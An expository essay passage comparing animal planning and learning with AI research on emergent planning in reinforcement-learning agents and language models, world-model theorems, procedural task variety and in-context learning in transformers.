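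*Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders, takes long detours to reach its prey. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson, a spider on a platform could see its prey and two routes towards it, one of which had a gap. The spider had to climb down first, which put the prey out of sight, but it still chose the complete route more often. A simple rule for moving its eyes might be enough to do this: follow a route back from the prey, turn back at any gap, and head for the place where the unbroken path begins. The spider would still be testing a route before walking it, but it could do so only while the route was in view.

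Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, come closer to showing that rats test options they can't see. Some hippocampal neurons fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can use their activity to estimate which place the rat's brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) found that when rats paused at a choice point, this activity represented places ahead of them, along one arm of the maze and then the other. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) recorded rats in an open arena with one reliable source of food. Before a rat set off for the food, its neurons often fired in a sequence that traced a path there from its current position. The sequence tended to match the route the rat then took, even when the rat had not made that journey before.

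The sequences look like options the rats were considering, but the recordings don't show that the rats compared the results of different paths, or that the sequences determined their choices. To test the second claim, researchers would have to replace one sequence with another and see whether the rat went somewhere else. This kind of experiment is much easier in an artificial network, because researchers can read and change every number inside it.

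### Planning that nobody programmed

Some AI systems plan because their designers built them to. DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of its environment and, before each move, searches through possible sequences of moves for the one with the best predicted results. Dreamer, a system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model and trains on sequences of events that the model generates. The environment affects what these models contain, but the designers chose to include a model and decided how the system would use it. To learn whether training can produce planning, researchers need to study model-free systems, which are built without these components.

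Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined one such agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent's network performs three rounds of computation before each move, but nothing in its design requires it to use them for planning.

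Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first represented a short route that would fail and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its internal routes became more accurate.

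The researchers then changed the agent's plans. In 200 levels, the agent could take either a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the activity for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and also added the activity for stepping onto the first square of the long path. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer of the network they changed. With random changes of similar size, it did so in about 30%. In another 200 levels, the researchers made the agent push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

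This experiment, which nobody had done with the rats' sequences, is strong evidence that the agent's internal routes guide its moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of plans that improved. Still, the network's predictions improve while the agent stands still, and there is no obvious reason they would if the network only reacted to the current board.

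### Rhymes and shared representations in language models

Language models produce one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line, rather than looking for one when it reaches the last word. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" were present. The model then ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead, changing earlier words to fit.

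They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

Results for other models depend on the test. *What's the Plan?* reports that in many models, adjusting internal activity in advance can change the rhyme or the answer to a question. Steering a model toward a rhyme doesn't show that it normally gets there that way, however. In *Where’s the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, but found that only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on that activity. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which one representation must help cause both the planned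 word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested something closer to response breadth. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand prompts, made the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then used these patterns to swap concepts inside the model without changing the prompt. When they replaced the pattern for France with the one for China while the model processed prompts about France, it named China's capital, language and continent.

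This bears on Papineau's worry that what looks like a vervet's single representation of an eagle might be several. If the model had a separate representation of France for each question, a single swap should not have changed all the answers. But the swap worked less consistently across a wider range of concepts, giving the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

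The same information can guide behavior without using these shared patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model seems to have one representation of the language for many purposes and others for routine writing. Frogs have a somewhat similar division, with separate visual systems for catching prey and avoiding obstacles.

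When the researchers suppressed the most active shared patterns across a broad range of the network's layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while its ability to classify a text's sentiment barely changed. They compare the shared patterns with the global workspace, from a theory that information in the human brain becomes consciously accessible when many specialized processes can use it. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their swaps test decoupling more directly than any of the animal experiments.

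### What an agent must know to reach many goals

These experiments examine the internals of particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved more generally that any agent that is good enough at enough goals contains a world model. They use "world model" in a narrow sense, for an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

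They assume an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can see the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The agent follows a rule $\pi$ that selects an action for any goal $\psi$ and any history of events. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible:

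$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi')$$

If $n$ is greater than 1, anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press it ten times and to choose, by its first action, between two ways to succeed: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. A perfect agent prefers "more than 2" to "at most 2", and "at most 3" to "more than 3". Because it switches at 3, we can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%.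 An imperfect agent's choices also let us estimate how often the door opens, but with a wider range.

For an agent with a failure rate $\delta$ of 10%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.07 for the same door when $n$ is 101, and 0.007 when $n$ is 10,001. An agent competent over longer sequences must therefore have a more accurate model. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at $n = 101$ is about 0.005, so the agent may be unable to distinguish it from an event that never happens.

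Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that depends only on the next state, even if we can't infer anything definite from its choices about how likely each outcome is. This is because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal, not how likely that action is to succeed.

The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at every goal, but the proof uses only a small set of goals. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The latter must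 have a failure rate below one half, and their choices give less accurate estimates.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover a world model from it, even though the table evaluates nothing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one. The theorem also doesn't show whether the information is in one place or scattered across many separate responses, so it isn't evidence of decoupled representation. Probes and interventions are still needed to find out.

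### Variety or the demands of the task

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could replace explanations that attribute human cognitive abilities to uncertain food supplies or complex social lives, since an agent needs a world model even for simple navigation in an environment without other agents. This seems premature, because the theorem establishes what a competent agent must know but doesn't explain why any lineage came to pursue so many goals. It does show that an agent with varied goals needs a world model even when its environment always follows the same rules.

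An agent needs to know more to handle changes in the rules of its environment than to handle a variety of goals. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) showed that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must learn what causes what. Suppose a thermometer always matches the temperature of a room. An agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other. But if someone warms the thermometer with a hand, an agent without that knowledge may turn off the heating.

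An agent's model of its environment can also improve without either kind of variety. In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete simulated household tasks and added two exercises: predicting what the agent would observe next and working out which action had caused a change. The exercises raised a small model's success rate from 72.8% to 77.4%. The environment and tasks were the same with and without the exercises, so the improvement came from what the model learned to predict about them.

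None of the animal experiments above compared animals from varied and uniform environments, so we can't tell from them whether variety caused the abilities they found. A jay that hides food has to deal with the future even if every winter is alike. Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver (2020) compared environments in a simulation where prey had to reach safety without being caught. Planning had little advantage over habit in very open or very cluttered surroundings. Its advantage was largest in a mixture of open ground and cover, where the prey could see far ahead and had several useful routes. This supports a link between planning and the structure of the environment.

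The task alone may explain why the rhyming models plan. The last word of a rhyming line limits which earlier words make sense, so a model that has already selected a rhyme can predict those words better. Training on varied text might still matter, because it gives the model more uses for the same representation. To separate the effect of the task from that of varied text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of more and less varied text and repeat the swaps.

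In Sokoban, the variety of levels and the delayed effects of mistakes probably both contributed to planning. If every game used the same level, the agent could succeed with a memorized list of moves, so variety made a more general method useful. But CoinRun's levels also varied, and an agent could deal with most of its obstacles one at a time. Sokoban makes looking ahead more valuable because a bad push may do no visible harm until many moves later. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They analyzed agents trained on a large set of levels and did not vary its size. Training separate copies of the same network on one, a hundred and ten thousand levels, and probing each for plans, would show how much the planning depends on variety.

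## Simulated agents trained on many generated tasks

To find out how much variety an agent needs, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained copies of the same network on different numbers of levels. Their paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 procedurally generated levels of a game and tested them on new ones. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, which is about 2 million steps per level for an agent with 100 levels and about 2,000 for one with 100,000.

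In almost all the games, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels even improved scores on the training levels, although agents had less practice on each. Agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on the same levels in a fixed order mastered the first several but did very badly when the order was random.

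Because the amount of training was the same, this is good evidence that variety itself matters. But it concerns only the variety that the level generator supplies, and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had also trained on 100,000 levels. The games are also designed to require very little memory. An agent can succeed on a new level using responses it already has, without learning anything during the level, much as *Aglantha* can flee from a predator it has never met.

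### How a network can learn without changing its weights

Training on many tasks can also produce in-context adaptation, in which an agent improves at a new task by using experience held in its memory, without any change to its weights. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different rates.

Suppose one arm gives a reward on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and a coin toss at the start of each 100-pull episode decides which is which. An agent that always pulls the same arm gets 50 rewards per episode on average. Another agent tries the left arm once, then stays with it if it gives a reward and switches permanently to the right arm if it doesn't. This agent settles on the better arm in 90% of episodes and averages about 82 rewards.

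The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase its average reward over all the tasks it may face:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $m$ is a task drawn from the collection $\mathcal D$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the rule $\pi$ selects each action $a_t$ using the episode's history so far. If no single action suits every task, the best rule first has to identify the task. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) likewise describes using the history to identify the current task and then choosing a strategy for it.

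Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit. Its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. The researchers then froze the network's weights and tested it on new episodes, where it did better than two standard algorithms for such problems but worse than the theoretical optimum. These scores average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show what this kind of training can achieve rather than its typical results. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) makes a stronger claim in its title, that such agents use evidence as well as probability theory allows.

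This is very close to the biological condition for learning. An episode is like a lifetime, the weights like what an animal inherits, and the activity in memory like what it learns. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier draw the same parallel, comparing the slow adjustment of weights to evolution and the fast adjustment within an episode to development. The better arm changes between episodes but not within them, like the berry that changed only between generations, so learning is useful.

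The network also needs a reliable cue. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance because, like Mery and Kawecki's control flies, it had nothing to learn from.

What the networks learn also fits the environment they trained in. In some of the bandit tasks, the two arms' chances of giving a reward always added up to 1, so pulling one arm gave information about the other. Networks trained on these tasks did better on them than networks trained on unrelated arms, but did worse than those networks when the arms were unrelated. This resembles the result for the flies that evolved to learn about odor better than color.

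In another task, the trained agent gave up immediate reward for information. It had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identified the arm that paid 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for guessing among the others, but the agent can then collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first.

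In other episodes, the better arm changed, sometimes often and sometimes rarely. The network had to infer the rate of change from its rewards. It behaved as though its learning rate was higher when changes were frequent, which is what animals should do according to the earlier models of memory.

### From a robot hand to XLand

Bandits differ from one another in only a few numbers, and later projects used much larger collections of tasks. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, with an algorithm that generated randomized simulations of increasing difficulty. The trained network could control a real hand, and networks with memory showed signs of learning during the test. This makes sense, because an agent trained on hands that each respond a little differently gains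 by finding out how the current one responds, whether it is simulated or real.

DeepMind's XLand combined procedurally generated 3D worlds with multiplayer games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The resulting agents appeared broadly capable on tasks outside their training, which they were tested on without practice. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) used an extended XLand to train the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which had to learn each task by trial and error.

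An XLand task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a sphere and a cube might be replaced by a pyramid when they come close together. The agent may have to trigger several rules to produce the object it needs, while other rules destroy objects and can make the goal unreachable. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them. The system can generate at least $10^{40}$ different tasks. AdA had several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory.

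With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed XLand tasks. Both AdA and the people improved over the first few attempts, and AdA's scores rose about as steeply as theirs, though the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA needed far more experience, however, to learn to adapt this quickly. It had trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even if each step is a single frame of the game, while the people had practiced on only 23 tasks.

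AdA's failures reflect its training environment. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. This situation almost never occurs in XLand. AdA also scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, so, unlike the bandit agent, it showed no sign of sacrificing early reward to explore. Bauer and colleagues suggest that not making this sacrifice may be the best policy in XLand, or that their method discouraged exploration by rewarding every attempt.

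"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" describes AdA's early attempts as "hypothesis-driven" because the agent tries different combinations of objects until one works. The description fits the behavior, but the behavior doesn't show that AdA represents hypotheses or predicts what a combination will do. Testing that would require probes and interventions like those used on the Sokoban agent.

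### Which experiments separate variety from scale

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of the literature on reinforcement learning environments, that the growing complexity of these environments has helped drive progress in the field. But networks and computing budgets grew over the same years, so the history alone can't separate these causes, just as the fossil record can't separate the causes of human brain growth. Experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence.

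| What the researchers varied | What stayed the same | Does it isolate variety? |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen: 100 to 100,000 levels | Game, network, training steps | Yes |
| AdA: 200 million or 25 billion available tasks | Network, teacher, method of choosing tasks, training steps | Yes |
| AdA: an empty room or 4,000 worlds | Approximate number of tasks, training steps | No, because the teachers and tests also differed |
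| AdA: random or selected tasks | Available tasks, network | No, it tests the selection of tasks |
| AdA: network size | Available tasks, teacher, training steps | No, it tests scale |

The second comparison is the most direct test of environment scaling in XLand. Agents trained on the larger pool of tasks did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Bauer and colleagues conclude that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool.

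The larger pool's benefit probably came from new worlds and games, rather than from new combinations of the same ones. Neither agent could have practiced most of the combinations in its pool. Each accepted task ran for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps allowed at most about 11 million tasks, or 6% of the smaller pool. But the smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, while the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An agent trained on the smaller pool therefore encountered each world about 12 times as often, and each game 10 times as often, as an agent trained on the larger one.

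In the empty-room comparison, the objects started in 5,000 different arrangements, so the number of tasks was similar, but the agents had no terrain to navigate. Making the network larger eventually reduced performance in the empty room but continued to improve it in the varied worlds. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of complexity from that of the teachers, because the agents first learned from different teachers. If complexity caused the difference, the result would fit the thesis well, since varied terrain calls for different responses.

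Agents did much worse when they trained on randomly chosen tasks than when an algorithm chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, so variety was not enough by itself. The better of two such algorithms favored tasks with a high estimated regret, as in the method that exposed shortcuts in the cheese maze. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand, but networks of the same total size succeeded when they had attention, a mechanism for looking up information from earlier steps. Larger networks and longer memories also helped, especially when the agent had many attempts. However, a large network that trained without a teacher did worse than a much smaller one.

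Episode length also mattered. Agents trained with at most 6 attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts, while those trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer. A longer memory helped further, but only when agents also had more attempts in training. As in the models of animal learning, memory is useful only if the agent lives long enough to use what it learns. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per condition, though Bauer and colleagues report that repeated runs varied little.

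### When other agents make the environment harder

Rival agents respond to one another automatically, whereas a level generator responds to the agents it trains only if someone adds an algorithm for it. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control*, Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues (2017) argued that an agent's complexity depends strongly on the complexity of its environment, and proposed a "cognitive arms race" in which agents drive one another to acquire more complex abilities.

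In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea with simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Both teams could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but no reward depended directly on using them.

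At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers later learned to jump in from ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million episodes, the seekers discovered they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders then began to lock every box before they built anything.

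One set of weights controlled both teams, so as the network improved, its own task became harder. This is the closest case so far to Levins and Lewontin's paired equations, in which organism and environment change each other. The next generation of players inherits a more capable opponent, as in Humphrey's account of social life. It does not inherit the shelters, which, unlike a beaver's dam, disappear at the end of an episode.

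Competition also directed the agents toward the differences between states that mattered. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved boxes a good deal when only the boxes' positions counted as part of the state, but much less when rotation and speed counted too. Such a world has endless new states to reach, and most of them are irrelevant to the agent.

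The physical environment still mattered when agents had rivals. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation in the surroundings, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for using boxes as movable shields. Scale mattered too, since agents trained with small batches of experience never reached the ramp defense. Baker and colleagues expect that the agents would not get past the sixth stage however long they trained, because the game has a limited number of useful strategies.

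The agents' skills were also narrower than they might look in the videos. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tests in the same simulator. On three, the agents did slightly better than networks with no previous training and curiosity-driven agents. On a test that required building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the networks with no previous training, although they had built shelters in millions of games. In Sterelny's terms, whatever guided shelter-building had little response breadth. The researchers suggest that training in more varied environments, where agents have to use a skill in more contexts, might produce skills that transfer better.

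Later work extended self-play to cooperation. One version of AdA spent half its training on two-player tasks with a shared goal, and its partners included earlier versions of itself. In tests, two copies of this agent divided the work and did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. Both conditions used the same trained agent, so the comparison shows that a capable partner helps during the test, not whether training with one helps.

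### Newer worlds and given goals

The tasks in Kinetix, which Michael Matthews and colleagues released in 2024, are two-dimensional physics problems that range from moving simple robots to playing small games. Agents trained on a very large number of randomly generated tasks could solve some tasks designed by people. With further training, they did better on hard tasks than agents trained from scratch. They had also trained much more in total, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

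Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is a neural network that produces an explorable world from a written description, so its designers don't have to program each world's layout or rules. The company has placed SIMA 2, an agent it announced that November, in such worlds. SIMA 2 follows instructions in 3D games and can practice on tasks that a language model sets and scores. But it is built on Gemini, a model already trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. Its success in an unfamiliar world is therefore weak evidence about how varied worlds affect a network that starts without such knowledge.

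Even a large collection of tasks can lack variety. Luo and colleagues distinguish an environment's dynamics, which determine what each action leads to, from a task, which adds a reward, a starting point and a time limit, so many tasks can share the same dynamics. XLand varies the dynamics as well as the tasks, because its rules change what happens when objects meet. But AdA always sees, moves and grasps in the same way, and its worlds contain only a few shapes and colors. An agent could learn to handle every XLand task and still be unable to cope with a change in how its body moves.

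The goals also come from outside the agent. AdA receives a code for each task's goal as part of its input, and a reward for every moment it meets that goal. It can find new ways to meet the goal, but it never has to choose one for itself. When the episode ends, its memory resets and the next task brings another goal. The hiders come closer to acquiring aims of their own, since nobody rewarded them for locking ramps. But they did so only because it helped them stay out of sight, the goal their designers had chosen.

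## Whether predicting varied text counts as a complex environment

AdA and the hide-and-seek agents trained by acting in their worlds. In pretraining, a language model only predicts the next token of text that people have already written. Text is varied, but under the environmental complexity thesis, that variety counts only if the text contains states that matter to the system and require different responses, and cues to those states.

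Suppose that half the documents in a collection are by British writers and half by American ones, and that one document contains ten words that the two groups spell differently. If a model gives the spelling the writer used a probability of $p$, its error on that word is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that ignores the earlier spellings gives each version 50%, so its total error on the ten words is 10 bits. If it instead uses the first spelling to predict the rest, its error is 1 bit on the first word and almost zero on the others. The best predictions therefore depend on the writer's nationality, and the earlier words are evidence of it even if the document never mentions it. The same is true of the writer's topic, expertise and purpose.

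Text therefore meets the definition if prediction error has the role that fitness has for animals. The substitution seems fair when the question is about flexibility, because training keeps whatever weights reduce the error. But a network might not infer a hidden fact even if doing so would improve its predictions. It could instead memorize what usually comes next, which doesn't help with unfamiliar material.

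### When networks learn from the sequence in front of them

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, distinguished between these possibilities using handwritten characters instead of words. They trained transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. Each training sequence contained eight character images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize them.

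In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call "bursty", the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times. The network could then find the label earlier in the sequence instead of remembering it. A second character also appeared three times, so repeating the most common label would not work. The researchers tested the network on new characters and assigned their labels afresh in every sequence, so it could do well only by using the labels in that sequence.

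Networks did well on this test only if their training data were bursty and contained many characters, each rare. When 90% of sequences were bursty, performance improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. This closely resembles Dridi and Lehmann's model, in which learning is most useful to animals that face many challenges in a lifetime but only a few at a time. The researchers were surprised that more varied drawings of each character also helped. The variation helped because it interfered with memorizing more than with learning from the sequence.

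Networks that learned well from the sequence tended to be bad at remembering fixed labels. Networks could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in many natural languages. The second most common item then appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Among 1,600 characters, the ten most common would account for about 37% of the images. The networks memorized the common characters but not the rare ones.

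Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of the same size on the same data, but these networks did not learn from the sequence. Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks did learn within an episode, but on bandit tasks where memorizing was useless. What a network learns from varied data therefore depends on its organization as well as on the data, as an internalist would expect.

### How many tasks it takes

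*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many different training tasks a transformer needs before it can handle new ones. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and predicts each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. The researchers trained networks on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and tested them on others.

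They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One knows the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving each task $w_i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w_i \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks. The other predictor, ridge regression, allows for every possible task. If $X$ and $y$ contain the inputs and outputs so far, it estimates

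$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

No method does better on new tasks.

For example, suppose there is one input, the training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the new task is $w = 3$, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in most of the experiments. If every example happens to be $x = 1$, $y = 3$, the predictor limited to the training tasks estimates $w$ as 1, the nearest training task, and more examples don't bring the estimate closer to 3. Ridge regression estimates 2.4 after one example and 2.9 after ten.

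With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the predictor limited to those tasks. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more examples of the same tasks. With 16,384 training tasks or fewer, this made the networks rely more on those tasks, while with 32,768 or more it made them better at new tasks.

Past this threshold, the networks no longer did as well as possible on their training tasks, and this shortfall allowed them to generalize. Larger networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold, perhaps because they could memorize more. Similarly, in Dridi and Lehmann's model, an animal with more memory slots needs to face more challenges before learning is worthwhile.

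The new tasks differed from the old ones only in eight numbers, so they were new only in a narrow sense. Louis Kirsch and colleagues tested a broader kind of novelty in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They produced huge numbers of tasks from one set of images by mixing the pixels at random and shuffling the labels. Networks trained on few of these tasks memorized them, but those trained on enough could learn to classify images from other datasets.

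More training can also remove flexibility. Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' smaller networks first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. With four times as many tasks, they trained about twice as long before turning away. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such changes as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better, but the solution becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. Networks therefore tend to learn the simple general rule first, and replace it with memorization only if there is enough data per task for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity.

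For flexibility, then, varied text can be a complex environment in the thesis's sense. Natural text is bursty and has many rare words, and a model that uses what it has just read makes better predictions. But these experiments used small networks and tasks the researchers could count. Nobody can list the tasks in a large collection of text, so we can't use the thresholds to work out how much text a large language model needs, or how varied that text must be.

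In pretraining, a model always outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and the CoinRun agent likewise had only a few buttons. An environment can still be complex when the form of output is this limited, as long as different states require different outputs.

### What prediction requires a model to represent

A network may respond correctly to a hidden state without having a general representation of it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules.

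Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers used simple probes to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. When the researchers changed the activity that represented one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Othello-GPT therefore had information about the board and used it to predict moves, rather than relying only on a list of common moves.

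However, the network may not have worked out the board in a unified way. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that it combined many local rules, some of which conflicted, into predictions that were usually right. They know of no evidence that it tried out future moves to find a winning one. In Sterelny's terms, this looks more like robust tracking than decoupled representation, since the network used many partial cues for one purpose, predicting the next move.

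A model can predict well without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions well. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the force acting on a planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the equations that best described them differed between samples of solar systems. A planet's next position is easy to predict from the shape of its path so far, so the network could predict positions well without representing the force.

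Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When these networks reconstructed a board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. This fits their training, which was to predict one move at a time. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, but the network doesn't need to distinguish them until then, because it will still have the full list of moves played.

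Training on prediction can produce more general mechanisms when shortcuts fail. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a transformer learned to trace variables through short programs. For example, if a program sets `a` to 5 and then sets `b` to `a`, the network has to work out that `b` is 5. The network relied on shallow rules early in training but later developed a procedure that worked regardless of the variables and their values.

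Another problem is that text contains errors. If most documents that mention bats describe them as blind, a good predictor has to give a high probability to the word "blind", although bats can see. Pretraining favors internal states that track what people write, so these states match the world only where the writing is accurate. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on people's judgments can change the function of such states, because it favors those that help produce accurate answers.

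Varied text can therefore lead a network to represent things it has never observed directly. But it doesn't guarantee one coherent representation that the network can use for many purposes. The swaps between France and China show that at least one large language model has some representations of that kind, while Othello-GPT shows that a network can predict well without them.

### Predictions without consequences

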